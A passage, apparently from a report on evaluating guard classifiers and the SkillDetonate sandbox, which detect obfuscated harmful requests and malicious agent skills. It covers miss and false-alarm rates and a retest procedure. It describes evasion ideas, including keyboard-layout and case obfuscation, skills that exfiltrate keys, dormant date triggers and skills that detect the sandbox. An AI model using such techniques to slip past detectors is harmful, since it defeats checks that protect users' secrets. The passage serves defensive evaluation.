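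The table also shows that normalisation would work better than training for some transformations. Converting every request to lower case would make requests in random capitals or all capitals identical to their lower-case versions. The miss rate for random capitals should then fall from 13.6% to 4.6%, and the false positive rate from 19.3% to 3.3%. The detector would still need the original text, because changing the case of encoded data can corrupt it.

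Comparing models trained with and without the same transformation is a better way to isolate the effect of training than comparing familiar transformations with new ones, because some transformations are harder to read than others. Oblakov and colleagues did this for text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, using an earlier version of their model. When the training included the other transformations but not this one, the model missed 62.6% of harmful requests typed in the wrong layout, compared with 35.7% when this one was included too.

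Training on a transformation may not help if the test implements it differently. At one stage, the model missed 67.5% of the requests written as if typed in the wrong keyboard layout, because the test set left five Russian letters unchanged while the training set replaced them with punctuation. The researchers changed the training version to match the test and later adjusted the mix of training data, and the released model missed 12.5%. On a standard Russian keyboard, those five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the original training version was probably closer to what people type. The lower miss rate therefore doesn't show how well the model would handle real text typed in the wrong layout.

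Fewer misses often came with more false alarms. The version just before the release missed 6.1% of wrong-layout requests but flagged 35.8% of benign ones. The researchers tried six more rounds of training data, and none improved both rates. A larger model may work better. In a separate run on the same obfuscated requests, the larger Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 15% and flagged 5% of benign ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 13% and flagged 13%. The larger model took about ten times as long.

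Training the same model again can also change its score by chance. Over three training runs with the same data and settings, F1 on obfuscated requests had a standard deviation of 0.011. The final adjustment before release raised F1 by only 0.003. Developers should therefore retrain several times before they attribute a small improvement to a fix.

Oblakov and colleagues fixed every transformation in advance and did not test attacks adapted to the released model, which anyone can download. As with other fixed test sets, a determined attacker would probably achieve higher miss rates than those in the table.

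### Runtime analysis

Runtime analysis examines what a skill does when it runs, so obfuscation that changes only the files should have little effect on detection. SkillDetonate, the detector presented in *Cloak and Detonate*, gives a skill to a coding agent in an isolated Linux container and records its system calls.

SkillDetonate never exposes real secrets. When the agent or a script opens a file on a list of sensitive files, such as an access key, it receives a unique marker instead. SkillDetonate follows the marker in three ways:

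- **Between programs.** If a program reads marked data, every file it writes afterwards also counts as marked. Encoding or encrypting the data doesn't break the trail.
- **Within a program.** SkillDetonate labels the values themselves, so it can follow data that a program encodes and sends without saving it to a file.
- **Through the agent.** The agent's model receives only the marker. If the marker appears in a command the model writes, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

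SkillDetonate flags a skill if marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list. It also flags skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources. If a skill creates new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent to carry out.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of the malicious samples in SkillJect, a benchmark of synthetic malicious skills, with a false positive rate of 2%. The malicious samples were 150 skills, each in its original form and in two disguised versions that the researchers designed themselves. The false positive rate is based on three alerts among 150 benign samples, apparently 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be 0.7% to 5.7%.

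The researchers used another team's obfuscation method to make a fourth version of each malicious skill, which made it a better test of generalisation. SkillDetonate detected 89.3% of these, compared with 98.0% of the originals.

The markers that track data mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the malicious skills but flagged 16% of the benign ones, because it couldn't distinguish a skill that only reads a key from one that sends it out.

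SkillDetonate detected an average of 87% of the wild samples from MalSkillBench across the original and two disguised versions. The researchers tested only 622 of the 703 wild skills because they couldn't reproduce the harmful effects of the other 81 in their sandbox. SkillDetonate caught about 545 of the 622 originals. Its recall on all 703 originals would be 77.5% if it missed every excluded skill and 89.0% if it caught them all. The benign skills came only from the synthetic benchmark, so the false positive rate for real marketplace skills is unknown.

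### Behaviour that never appears

In most of SkillDetonate's misses on wild skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. Other missed skills needed a server that no longer existed or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 900-second limit. Replacing the agent with a more cautious model could lower SkillDetonate's recall even if nothing else changed, because the new model might refuse more of the harmful steps.

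Running a skill for longer than the 60 seconds that Liu and colleagues allowed won't help much with dormant triggers, because a skill that waits for a date next month will do nothing in 900 seconds. Evaluators can change the sandbox's clock and hostname, simulate services and run the skill with several tasks, but they can't try every condition. A skill may also behave differently if it detects the sandbox.

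The sandbox can also hide the data an attack needs. SkillDetonate reports every file as missing unless it belongs to the skill or is on the list of sensitive files. Recipe-scaler, the invented skill that copies a user's recipes to an outside server, would find no recipes to copy, so SkillDetonate would probably miss it. SkillDetonate also misses skills that only slant the agent's answers.

A result of "no violation" can mean either that the skill is harmless or that its harmful part never ran. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can record which scripts ran and which instructions the agent followed, and report incomplete runs separately.

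SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill on the synthetic benchmark. At that speed, scanning the almost 900,000 skills ESET counted would take about 38,000 hours of sandbox time, or about 16 days with 100 sandboxes. Rescanning them all daily would require around 1,600 sandboxes. A marketplace could save time by running only new, changed or suspicious skills in the sandbox, but it would then never run any skill there that the initial check had wrongly cleared.

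### A retest procedure

Before anyone starts on a fix, the evaluator should set aside whole classes of concealment. Similar transformations should go on the same side of the split. For example, if the developers trained on random capitals, testing on all capitals does not test a new class. The people who write the rules or prompts should not have access to the held-out samples. If there are enough samples, the developers can repeat the process with a different class held out each time.

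All versions of a skill should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, as should samples from the same campaign. Checking for copies afterwards is not enough. Oblakov and colleagues' model caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian test set, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data. Their check could not detect copies that had been translated or obfuscated, so the true overlap may be higher.

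Suppose a detector misses scripts encoded with a particular tool, and its developers use some of those misses to make a fix. The retest gives these results for 100 samples of each kind:

| Samples | Old version flagged | New version flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses used to make the fix | 0 | 100 |
| New malicious skills, same encoding tool | 40 | 92 |
| New malicious skills, different encoding tool | 40 | 55 |
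| New malicious skills, held-out class | 50 | 49 |
| Benign skills, same encoding tool | 8 | 37 |
| Benign skills, plain | 3 | 3 |

The fix works on new skills, but mostly on those that use the same tool, and it doesn't help with the held-out class. The detector also flags far more encoded benign skills than before, so part of the improvement may come from treating the encoding itself as malicious. Testing only plain benign skills would not have shown this.

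The evaluator also needs a private test set that the developers never see. Even if they receive only a total score, they can gradually fit the detector to the set by keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 80%, and the evaluator tests them on 150 malicious samples. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 85% by chance. Versions of the same detector usually make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the evaluator should still limit the number of tests and publish how many there were. Submitting the samples to a hosted scanner that keeps or shares files could also expose them.

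Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and tested the finished model on them once. It missed 9.0% of the attacks, slightly less than on their main development set. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% on the main development set and 19% on the English one. The new replies were mostly role-play, which may explain much of the difference. Without this private set, the researchers might have reported only the much lower false-positive rates from development.

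As with matched pairs, it is best to test the old and new versions on the same samples during the same period, then count the detections gained and lost. Each result should include the date and the versions of the detector, its rules, any language model and, for runtime analysis, the agent and sandbox.

A change to any of these is a reason to test again, and so is a new class of concealment in samples found in the wild. The evaluator should report results for the new class separately and keep the original set unchanged, so that totals for the original set can still be compared with those from earlier tests.
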